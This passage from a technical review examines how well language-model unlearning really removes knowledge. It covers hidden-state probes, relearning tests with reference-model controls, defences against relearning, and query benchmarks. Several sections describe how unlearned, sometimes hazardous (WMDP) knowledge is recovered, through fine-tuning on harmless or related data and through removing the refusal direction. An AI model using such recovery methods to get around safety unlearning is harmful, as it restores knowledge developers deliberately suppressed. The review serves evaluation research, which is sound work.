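Reisizadeh and colleagues formalize this in a theorem that bounds the information in the hidden state and in the output separately. Their proof treats part of the hidden state as random noise unrelated to the prompt. An ordinary model computes its hidden state deterministically from the prompt, so the bounds don't strictly apply to it. The geometric argument still holds, but it only shows that a model could hide information this way.

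The experiments have to show that this happens, but they lack an important control. The probe trains on most of the forget set, so it could learn some of the forgotten material itself. A random split would put about 16 of the 20 questions about each TOFU author in the probe's training data. For Llama 3.2 1B, the copied decoder has about 263 million weights (128,256 tokens times 2,048 numbers per hidden state), so it has plenty of capacity to learn. Running the same procedure on a reference model would show how much the probe contributes, but Reisizadeh and colleagues did not probe one.

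The methods also suppressed little on TOFU. Before unlearning, 26.7% of the model's replies gave the right answer, and after NPO 18.6% still did. We would expect the hidden states to contain the answers that the model was still giving.

### Training against the probe

The proposed fix, PARS, adds the probe to the unlearning loss:

L = L(forget) + α · L(retain) − β · L(probe).

L(probe) is the average loss of the best probes that can be trained on a few chosen layers. It is subtracted, so training favors changes to the model that make even those probes fail. PARS uses NPO as the forget loss. In the table, "best of 64" is the leak@k score with 64 sampled replies.

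| Method | TOFU: forgotten answers | TOFU: best of 64 | TOFU: retained answers | News: forgotten answers | News: best of 64 | News: retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 26.7 | 84.3 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 96.4 | 55.2 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 29.6 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 41.8 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 35.4 | – | – | – |
| SAM | – | – | – | 42.3 | 83.3 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 34.7 | 40.1 | 80.6 | 41.7 |

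PARS leaks less than the other methods in the table, but the improvement is modest. According to the paper's introduction, PARS achieves perfect forgetting on TOFU and cuts leakage by 82.7% across 64 samples, but the detailed results show a forget score of 13.0 and a cut of about 13%. PARS also added two hours of training on each benchmark.

### Measuring what two models share

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, define residual knowledge by comparing a model before and after unlearning. Let Y record whether a question came from the forget set. Let B be the hidden state that the original model forms for that question, and U the one that the unlearned model forms. The mutual information I(Y; B), measured in bits, is how much B reduces the uncertainty about Y. They split it into two parts:

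I(Y; B) = (information only in B) + (information in both B and U).

They call the first part unlearned knowledge and the second residual knowledge.

To estimate the shared part, they train a linear probe on each model's hidden states. Both probes have to predict Y well and agree with each other. Residual knowledge is then the initial uncertainty about Y minus the probes' average loss. If half the questions come from the forget set, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Two probes that are always right would give a residual of 1 bit, and two that can only guess would give 0.

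The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. The last column adds the two parts together.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
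| Reference model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

All these methods pass TOFU's test of forget quality but leave 40 to 200 times as much residual knowledge as the reference model. Results for Gemma and Qwen models were similar.

By definition, the two parts add up to the information in the original model. Every row uses the same original model, so the sum should be constant, but it rises from 0.63 to 0.89. At least one of the two columns therefore does not measure exactly what the definition describes.

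The very low score for the reference model is also hard to explain. A model's hidden states for a question about an author depend on the author's name, even if the model never trained on that author. A probe trained on some questions about an author could therefore use the name to label the rest, and this should work on the reference model too. If the probe is instead tested on new authors, the original model's hidden states should contain few clues, because that model trained on both groups in the same way.

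The measure also tests whether a hidden state marks a question as part of the forget set, not whether it contains the fact itself. A hidden state could show that a question about Ji-Yeon Park belongs to the forget set without showing that her books are about leadership. This may be why the two studies disagree about RMU, which has the lowest residual knowledge by this measure but leaked heavily when Reisizadeh and colleagues decoded answers on WMDP.

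Goel and colleagues then checked whether residual knowledge predicts how easily someone can recover the forgotten material. They used two known recovery methods, fine-tuning on a few harmless examples and removing the direction in the hidden states linked to refusal. Residual knowledge correlated with recovery success at 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the direction. A standard membership inference score predicted success less well in every case, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.51.

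These correlations make the measure useful as a warning sign, but they don't show that the residual knowledge makes recovery possible. A method that barely changes a model will leave a high residual and be easy to reverse, whatever the probes detect.

### Changing the output but not the internal signature

Rupa and Andy looked for a general sign that a model has memorised a text. Pythia-70M can recite the MIT software licence, which begins "Permission is hereby granted". They wrote a paraphrase that the model had not memorised, beginning "Permission is explicitly denied", and did the same for several other texts. They then trained a probe on most of these pairs and tested whether it could classify a held-out pair.

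A probe might succeed because any two versions of a text differ in some consistent way. To measure this, the researchers repeated the test with two unmemorised paraphrases of each text and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the original accuracy. The difference averaged 35 percentage points for Pythia-70M, 19 for GPT-2 Medium and 30 for Mistral 7B.

This subtraction is imperfect because both paraphrases of the licence deny permission while the original grants it, so the probe could partly be detecting this difference in meaning. A larger test avoided the problem by comparing 30 passages from Pythia's own training data with less well memorised documents from the same sources. It still found a lead of 41 points at the best layer.

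They then applied four unlearning methods and their own method, PGA, to Pythia-70M. The second column shows how far the average log-probability of the memorised tokens fell. Capability is the original model's perplexity on other text (a measure of how badly it predicts) divided by the unlearned model's.

| Method | Drop in recall | Capability kept | Probe accuracy, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0 | 100% | 0.929 |
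| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 1.9% | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 38.9% | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 67.0% | 0.857 |
| Refusal training | 1.05 | 79.4% | 0.929 |
| PGA | 3.25 | 88.6% | 1.000 |

Gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training all changed the model's output but not the probe's accuracy. RMU barely affected recall, so we can learn little about hidden traces from its results.

The accuracies in this table come from a test with only 14 items, and correspond to 12, 13 or 14 correct answers. A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels also reaches 0.929 (13 of 14) at least 5% of the time if the tester picks the best of five layers.

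An experiment on a tiny model that had memorised nine strings is more convincing because it includes a control model. Rupa and Andy trained this control, which had the same design but never stored the strings, and then trained the first model to imitate it. The first model's probability of reciting a string fell from 0.98 to about 0.00003, close to the control model's. But the probe still classified 92% of cases correctly at its best layer, compared with 66% for the control model, so the two models differed internally even though they behaved almost identically.

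It is unclear how far this extends to TOFU and MUSE, where the knowledge comes from fine-tuning. When Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a secret, the probe trained on naturally memorised text did no better than chance on that secret.

PGA trains the model so that memorised texts and their paraphrases score the same along the probe's direction, and leaves other directions alone. It reduced recall at a low cost, but a new probe then got every case wrong. An auditor who saw an accuracy of 0% might conclude that the signature was gone. In fact, anyone could reverse the probe's answers and be right every time, which is why the table gives PGA 1.000. The corrected score is

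max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy).

This correction also raises the score of a probe that only guesses, to an average of 0.656 with seven texts, so testers must compare a probe's corrected score with scores from shuffled labels instead of with 0.5.

### What a probe can find in a model that never saw the data

The main objection to all this evidence is that a probe can find structure that did not come from the forget set. The clearest demonstration is in image classifiers.

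Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made image classifiers forget whole categories. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10, has ten categories, including airplanes, birds and ships. They also trained reference models without the forgotten category. These models never output the missing label, so their accuracy on it was 0%. The researchers then froze the hidden layers and trained a linear probe on pictures from all ten categories. On the reference model, the probe correctly classified 77.4% of the pictures from the category left out of the model's training.

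Gao and colleagues attribute this to the transfer of learned features. Features that help a network tell birds from ships presumably also help it recognize airplanes, and the probe needs only a few labelled examples to combine those features.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) ran a similar test in *Erased, but Not Gone*. The table shows how well a probe recognised the forgotten category on CIFAR-10 in each study. Every unlearned model listed had 0% output accuracy on that category.

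| Model | Gao and colleagues | Yong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| Reference | 77.4% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 46.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | – |
| Random labels | 92.5% | – |
| SSD | – | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | – | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | – | 83.4% |

The probe finds no sign of residual knowledge after SCRUB, because its 74.8% accuracy is below the 77.4% it reaches on the reference model, which was not trained on the forgotten category. Without that comparison, 74.8% would look like a serious failure. The comparison also strengthens the case against unlearning with random labels. Training on the forgotten category had raised the probe's accuracy by only 16.6 points, from 77.4% to 94.0%, and 15.1 of those points remained after random-label unlearning.

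Sometimes the probe can't measure forgetting. When Gao and colleagues removed one category from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories, the probe scored 85.2% on the reference model and 75.0% on the original, so the original's score doesn't show what that model learned from the forgotten pictures.

Both studies used the same type of network on CIFAR-10, but their reference scores differ by 32 points. Training details evidently affect the score a lot, so a reference score from one study cannot serve as the baseline for another.

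Retrained models also differ from one another. Yong and colleagues trained ten such models and used the spread between them as the normal range for six measures of internal similarity. SCRUB matched the reference on the probe but fell outside the range on all six measures. Yong and colleagues take a result outside the range to mean that a model differs from a retrained one, but a model inside the range may still retain something the measures miss.

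Output tests still can't show whether unlearning has changed a model's hidden states. Gao and colleagues also applied seven unlearning methods to the last layer alone, which left every hidden state unchanged. Output accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 category nevertheless fell to 0.01% or less with each method.

### Controls for language models

The objection applies to some facts more than others. A probe can't recover an invented author's date of birth from general features of language, but those features may well improve its predictions of the author's genre or nationality from the name. They will also help it identify a topic.

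Even untrained language models can give positive results. In one of Rupa and Andy's controls, a Pythia-70M model with random weights had an average lead of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained model. In the last layer, though, the untrained model had no lead, while the trained one led by 24 points. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) also found that probes could read certain properties of numbers from an untrained model well above chance. In its main experiments, probes trained on random labels scored at chance, so a test with shuffled labels would not have revealed the problem.

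Different controls therefore rule out different explanations. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses several of those in the table.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same probe on a reference model | The probe reads general features, or the answer follows from retained facts |
| The same probe on an untrained model | The network's design and the input text are enough |
| A probe that sees only which words are in the prompt | The question gives the answer away |
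| Random numbers in place of hidden states | The probe can fit any data of that size |
| Shuffled labels | The score is due to chance |
| Test questions about people absent from the probe's training data | The probe learned the forgotten material itself |

For facts, the comparison with a reference model matters most because it accounts for everything a model could know without training on the forget set. Goel and colleagues made this comparison, and Rupa and Andy made a close equivalent on their tiny model.

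*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) copies hidden states from one model into another and measures how well the forgotten answer can be recovered, without training a probe on the answers. It scores only the words that name the answer, since any model can predict the stock phrases around them. It also includes a model trained on the retain set alone.

### Hidden traces and indirect questions

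None of these studies tests whether a trace of a fact in the hidden states predicts that the model can answer reversed or multi-hop questions about it. Reisizadeh and colleagues decoded answers to direct questions and continuations of articles, Goel and colleagues predicted which set a question came from, and Rupa and Andy studied memorised passages.

The closest studies provide related evidence but not a direct test. Wang and colleagues reported with UGBench that forgotten answers re-emerge in a model's middle layers, and Shah and colleagues traced one surviving two-hop answer through the layers. Qian and colleagues included multi-hop questions in their recovery tests but measured replies, not hidden states.

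Even if a probe finds a trace of a forgotten fact, reversed or multi-hop questions may not reach it. A probe on "Who is the author of The Shining?" reads the hidden states that this question produces. "Which books did Stephen King write?" produces different ones, and if a model stores the two directions separately, a trace of one is little evidence of the other. To answer a multi-hop question, the model must also use the trace in a further step, and the Pythia experiment shows that a model may not use what a probe can read.

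Removing a trace can show whether a model's behaviour depends on it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German, then French, then German again. These models needed 14.3% fewer training steps than models that had not been trained on German before, but lost this advantage when the researchers replaced their earliest layers. A similar test for a forgotten fact would remove its trace and check whether the model can still answer the reversed question.

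## Relearning after unlearning

A probe may find a trace of a fact even if the model never uses that trace. Relearning is another way to look for residual knowledge. A tester briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model, then asks about the forgotten facts again. If the model now answers correctly, the fine-tuning either taught it the facts afresh or undid whatever was keeping them out of its replies.

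Suppose a developer has made a model forget who wrote each of 500 novels, including The Shining. A tester fine-tunes the model on who wrote 400 of the others, then asks it who wrote The Shining. The fine-tuning data never mentions Stephen King, so if the model now names him, the fact was very probably still in its weights.

If the tester instead trains the model on "Who is the author of The Shining?" and its answer, a correct reply proves much less, because a model that had never heard of the book would learn the same thing. To separate the two explanations, the tester has to give a retrained reference model exactly the same training:

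residual effect = (unlearned model's score after training) − (reference model's score after the same training).

The second term also accounts for anything the training data helps a model to guess.

### Testing facts left out of the training

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the training text had given 1949 instead, a method that removes the fact should still produce the same final weights, apart from random variation. With θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer, the final weights must carry no information about the answer:

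I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Nobody can compute how much information about unlearned facts remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with held-out facts. They split the forget set into 628 facts (T) and 157 facts (V). They make the model unlearn all of them, then fine-tune it on T and test it on V. The facts must be independent enough that knowing T doesn't help in guessing V.

Their four datasets cover the years of major twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions, and the birth years of invented people. Llama 3 8B knew the first three from its original training and learned the birth years through fine-tuning. It unlearned the facts as plain sentences, while the later training and testing used multiple-choice questions. The score is

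recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after training on T).

For facts from the original training, the rate was at least 88% with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, among models that lost no more than 5% of their retain accuracy. Even after harsher unlearning with RMU, which cut retain accuracy to 25%, the extra training still left the model able to answer many of the held-out questions about years.

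The recovery rate cannot fall to zero, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scores 70%, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of 61.6%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, the model still has 81% of the original's accuracy, so most of the knowledge is still there.

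The results differed for the invented birth years, where the rate stayed high after RMU but fell below 35% after the other two methods. Here Deeb and Roger also had a control model that had never learned any of the birth years. After training on T, it scored at most 31.2% on V, so T contained little information about the answers in V.

This result reversed an earlier one. Roger (2024), in the blog post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, explains that the researchers could recover the unlearned facts with the first version of the dataset, which mistakenly gave some people two different birthdays, but not after they fixed the error. Roger concludes that synthetic facts added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

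Another explanation, from a commenter on the post, is that random birthdays have nothing in common, so training on some of them cannot bring back the rest. Roger replied that the exact years of historical events also seem unrelated to one another, but those did come back.

A low recovery rate does not prove removal either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not uncover V. Deeb and Roger tested one difficult case. They taught a model birth years through the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%.

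### Training on loosely related text

A person trying to recover a fact may not have other items from the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether related text is enough, and checked that this text did not contain the answers.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B memorised part of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then unlearned it. The researchers then trained the model on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4. At each stage, they asked it to complete 15 passages from the book and measured the average ROUGE-L score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.84 before unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered it to 0.19, and training on the character facts raised it to 0.78. The same training raised the score from 0.03 to 0.72 after unlearning with NPO, and from 0.03 to 0.44 after SCRUB. The character facts do not contain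 the novel's wording, so the model must have kept much of it through unlearning.

The researchers also tested relearning with part of the forget set. They first had Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then chose one book title for each author and retrained the model only on text from the forget set that did not mention those titles. After light unlearning, the retrained model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made the titles harder to recover.

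In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained unlearned models on unrelated data. This almost completely restored performance on unlearning benchmarks, even though the models could not have learned the answers from that data.

Hu and colleagues then studied why training on one piece of text brings back another. They had Llama 2 7B memorise long strings of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared a varying number of times. After the model had unlearned the strings, they trained it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and counted how often the model then wrote "Mark".

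| Amount of relearning | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Medium | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| Heavy | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

One half of the pair restored the other more easily when the original association was stronger. This suggests that well-connected facts, such as who wrote The Shining, would be among the easiest to bring back, although the experiment used only strings of names. In a related comparison of relearning texts, text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, a list of women's names did so 20% of the time, and gibberish 9%.

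### Four kinds of forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, ICML, 2026) sorts the results of unlearning by two criteria. Forgetting is "catastrophic" if accuracy falls sharply on the retain set as well as the forget set, and "reversible" if relearning brings accuracy on the forget set back close to its original level.

Their main experiments train Yi-6B, an open model, to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The table gives an example of each kind, with accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning.

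| Kind of forgetting | Example | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | One request, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other predictions | 71.0 → about 77 | 58.5 → about 65 |
| Reversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, mild gradient ascent | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, harsh gradient ascent | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
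| Irreversible, not catastrophic | 50 requests, gradient difference limited to influential weights | 37.8 → 46.9 | 55.9 → 58.3 |

The first three models relearned from the forget set itself, which makes their scores on it hard to interpret. The second model ended with 80.8% accuracy, above its original 78.9%. The model had just trained on the test material, which would explain the gain more simply than Xu and colleagues' suggestion that unlearning can reinforce features of the forgotten data.

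The retain scores are better evidence that the knowledge survived the collapse. The second model's accuracy on the retain set rose from 14.4% to 65.2%, although it was retrained only on forgotten text. Xu and colleagues found that quantization and adversarial prompts could not restore models in this state, so a tester who tried only those methods would have concluded that the knowledge was lost.

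The last kind is the goal of unlearning, but its example was tested less strictly, because relearning used half of the retain set rather than the forget set. In the main experiments, as little as 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Xu and colleagues therefore call the result "seemingly irreversible".

The first kind is also less clear than its name suggests. The single request in the table lowered the model's score by 7.9 points on the forget set and 7.0 on the retain set, so there was little selective forgetting to reverse. In another of their examples, NPO after six requests, accuracy on the forget set did not recover at all. It was 71.6% after unlearning and 71.2% after relearning.

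Other recent papers also test their own methods by training on the forgotten material. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method and PDU both do worse after one pass through the forget set. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) measures how many training steps a model needs to regain 90% of its original performance. It reports 820 steps after its own method, compared with 290 after NPO with a penalty on other changes. Deeb and Roger had already objected to such counts because, without a baseline, they don't show whether a fact was hidden or gone.

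### Giving a reference model the same training

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) provide that baseline in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors from Llama 3.2 1B, then trained each unlearned model on the retained authors, the forgotten authors or both. They gave the same training to a reference model that had not previously been trained on the forgotten authors.

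Chen and colleagues measure extraction strength. If an answer has n tokens, and the model needs at least the first k to complete the rest exactly, the score is 1 − k/n. The table shows averages over three sizes of forget set, after one pass through the relearning data. FRP is their own method.

| Model | Before relearning | Retained authors | Forgotten authors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
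| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| FRP | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 |

The reference model hardly changed, even when it trained on the forgotten authors, so one pass was too little to teach the answers. Nearly all of the rise in the other rows must therefore come from knowledge that survived unlearning. Training on the retained authors alone brought some of it back. These findings also limit what we can conclude from the result with invented birth years, because TOFU's authors are synthetic too, and here gradient difference left plenty to recover.

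Chen and colleagues found that training on the forgotten and retained authors together recovered the most for every unlearned model, but training on the forgotten authors alone often recovered no more than training on the retained ones. In a separate comparison with another RMU model, the score went from 0.035 to 0.039 with retained authors, 0.038 with forgotten authors and 0.461 with both. Their conclusion that access to the forgotten examples makes relearning powerful is broader than these results support.

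Differences in the amount of training may explain part of this. With the largest forget set, one pass covers 400 questions when training on forgotten authors, 3,600 when training on retained authors, and 4,000 when training on both. A fair test of the forgotten examples would use the same number of training steps in each case.

Longer training weakens every method they followed. The next table shows the extraction strength after repeated passes through both sets of authors.

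| Passes | Reference model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

After ten passes the reference model scores 0.365, so by then the training is teaching it the answers from scratch. NPO still leads it by 0.455, up from 0.069 after one pass. RMU's lead peaks at 0.810 after five passes and then shrinks, because RMU has almost reached the maximum score while the reference model is still improving. Training too briefly may miss residual knowledge, but with too much training all the models will eventually score about the same.

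FRP zeroes the weights that matter for forgotten text but not for retained text. The update to a weight is proportional to the signal passing through it, so if retained text sends little signal through those weights, training on it cannot easily rebuild them. The protection weakens when the training includes forgotten text, because that text does send a signal through them. FRP also reduces general performance somewhat. Its combined score for retained abilities was 0.494 before relearning, compared with 0.596 for the reference model.

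*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also compares unlearned models with a retrained model when training Llama 2 on TOFU's forget set. Models that had unlearned through gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training regained the answers quickly. The paper's own method slowed relearning, but not to the retrained model's pace.

### When little comes back

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied the same amount of relearning to models that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous topics by different methods. They compared each model's regained accuracy with the changes unlearning had made to its weights.

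To measure the change, they calculate how sensitive the loss on a body of text is to each weight. If F holds the average squared gradients before unlearning and F′ the same quantities afterwards, the change is

‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖.

They calculate this for the forgotten topics, for neighbouring topics and for general text. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Effect on the model | Methods | Accuracy regained, in points |
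|---|---|---|
| Almost none | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large on the forgotten topics, small on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large on general text | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The models in the first and last rows regained almost no accuracy, but neither group had forgotten selectively. Those in the first row had lost hardly any accuracy, so they had little to regain, while those in the last row had collapsed and the relearning was too brief to repair them. If a paper reported only the accuracy regained, both groups would look more resistant to relearning than RMU.

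Even within the middle group, the amount regained depends on how much the model lost. DPO, a preference-training method, had reduced accuracy on the forgotten topics by 9.3% of its original level, while RMU had reduced it by 48.4%. A better comparison would divide the accuracy regained by the accuracy lost and leave out models that lost very little or collapsed.

Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they added random noise to a model's weights. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions barely fell, and relearning did not raise it. Adding noise therefore looked more resistant to relearning than their own method when measured by the change in accuracy, even though it had removed nothing.

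Relearning tests take a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for a measure that predicts the outcome. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) proposes J-Access, a score calculated before relearning. It correlated at only 0.35 with how much knowledge returned but at −0.70 with the number of steps needed, so models with higher scores tended to recover faster. According to the paper, a low score does not necessarily mean the knowledge was deleted. Chen and colleagues' measure compares the weights that changed with those that matter for forgotten and retained text. It correlated at −0.78 with recovery, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. These measures can help testers choose which models to test first, but testers still have to run the relearning.

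### A defence based on minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make forgetting harder to reverse. They studied the directions along which a model's hidden states vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. The researchers found that unlearning mainly changes the dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change.

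Their theory approximates the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k as

1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · t),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, t is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps for the same recovery. Their method, MCU, therefore removes the average hidden state and the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts mainly on the minor ones.

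They tested it with Deeb and Roger's held-out design. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the years of historical events. Before unlearning, the model scored 68.4% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction. CIR is an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the weight updates.

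| Method | After unlearning | After training on other facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 30.8 | 54.9 | 52.0 |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7 | 37.4 | 57.1 |
| RMU with both | 31.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 60.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.0 | 49.5 | 61.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 64.6 |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

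CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU alone improved RMU by 9 points and MLP Breaking by 2, and adding it to CIR lowered the final score further. MLP Breaking with both CIR and MCU had a final score of 30.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, with little loss on MMLU.

Xiao and colleagues also report the gap between accuracy before and after relearning, which can be small because a method removed less knowledge to begin with. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR cut this gap from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of the reduction came from lower accuracy after relearning (31.6% instead of 37.2%), and the rest came from higher accuracy before it (25.9% instead of 20.2%).

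The main results do not include a reference model. General knowledge of history could help a model narrow down an event's date, so the right baseline for the years may be above 25%, and the best scores may already be close to it. But the tests also use a limited amount of relearning. Xiao and colleagues argue that updates along minor directions largely cancel out however long training lasts. This is worth checking directly, because in Chen and colleagues' results NPO looked fairly resistant after one pass and much less so after ten.

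Reference models are still uncommon in this work. *Distance Is Not Enough* and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* apply the same relearning to a reference model as to the unlearned models, and Deeb and Roger have an equivalent control for the invented birth years. In their main results, Hu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Ataee and Triantafillou compare relearned models only with the original and unlearned ones.

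### From one direction to the other

None of these experiments trains a model on one direction of a fact and tests the other. Deeb and Roger change the format between unlearning and relearning but don't compare directions. Hu and colleagues came closest with a test on names, in which training on "Anthony" brought back "Mark", but they kept the names in their original order and did not train on "Mark" to see whether "Anthony" returned.

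Retraining an unlearned model on reversed questions could help show whether the original fact remains in its weights. Because of the reversal curse, training on "Which novel about the Overlook Hotel did Stephen King write?" should do little to teach a new model who wrote The Shining. If an unlearned model started naming King again after that training, the answer would more probably have come from knowledge left in its weights than from the new data. Giving the same training to a reference model that never learned the fact could confirm this.

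The training would also repeat King's name, which might make the model more likely to answer any question about an author with "King". Asking who wrote *Dune* would test for this.

The same approach could show whether NPO removed or only suppressed the reversed answers about the Challenger disaster in SUITE. A tester could retrain the model on direct questions about some of the facts and ask reverse questions about the others. But those reverse questions all have the same answer, so if the model gives it, retraining might only have made the model more likely to output that word again. Facts whose reverse questions have different answers would make a better test.

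## Building query sets that cover a fact's relations

All of SUITE's reversed questions on a topic have the same answer, so they can't show which of the 25 facts a model has kept. To write better questions, a tester needs a list of facts related to the target, including other facts about the same subject and facts that can be combined with it in multi-hop questions. Researchers have taken these lists from public knowledge graphs, from the text to be forgotten, and from the model's own answers.

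### Where the facts come from

A public knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple with a named relation, so a program can reverse the triple or chain it to another one. FaithUn uses Wikidata this way, and Wei and colleagues use YAGO3-10. The graph is independent of the model, so it can include facts that the model encodes but did not output when prompted. However, public graphs have gaps, and a private person who wants their data deleted may not appear in one.

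The text to be forgotten is a natural source when a publisher wants a book or a set of articles removed. A tester can also compare it with the text the model should keep. But software has to turn the sentences into triples, and it makes mistakes.

The model's own answers require no outside data and show what this particular model will state. Shah and colleagues build their graphs from such answers. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) also starts from the target's name and asks about each item the model recalls, because a single request for a description gives an incomplete answer. It uses the resulting graph to choose both the facts to forget and the neighbouring facts to keep. But a model can omit facts it knows and invent others. Peleg and colleagues also object that a model can put facts in the wrong group when it decides which to forget and which to keep.

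*Making LLMs Truly Forget* combines these sources. It uses GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to build the reference graph, and its targets are all facts that the tested model recognised. The unlearning method then searches for supporting facts separately, so its search does not affect what the test covers. However, the targets are the 100 recognised facts with the most supporting paths, so the results describe unusually well-connected facts.

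### How GONE builds its questions

GONE, Dahal and colleagues' March 2026 benchmark, has the widest range of question types for a single triple. Its main part uses seven Wikidata relations, such as a country's capital, a film's director and a person's citizenship. Dahal and colleagues kept only well-known entities, those with at least 12 links to Wikipedia and its sister sites. A second part uses ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge such as what a tool is used for.

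DeepSeek-V3 wrote the queries, both as questions and as fill-in-the-blank sentences. A filter removed ambiguous queries and any that contained their own answer. Dahal and colleagues then kept only those that the original model answered correctly. The table shows how many queries the design calls for and how many the dataset contains.

| Kind of query | Planned per fact, in each format | Questions in the dataset | Fill-in-the-blank queries |
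|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 180 | 144 |
| Paraphrased | 2 | 305 | 263 |
| Inverse | 1 | 110 | 102 |
| Two-hop | 2 | 254 | 134 |
| Three-hop | 1 | 63 | 59 |
| Retained fact | 1 | 122 | 130 |

The design calls for one direct, one inverse and one three-hop question per fact, but the dataset has 180 direct questions, 110 inverse ones and 63 three-hop ones. Many facts therefore lack an inverse question, a three-hop question, or both.

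The retained facts have the same subject as the forgotten one, and three checks keep the two apart:

1. The relations must belong to separate families. If the model has to forget an award Einstein won, the test can still ask where he was born, but not where he received an award.
2. The two objects must have no direct link in the graph.
3. A search from the forgotten object must not reach the retained object within three steps.

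Taken literally, the third check is impossible to pass, because both objects connect to the same subject and are only two steps apart. The search presumably excludes paths through that subject.

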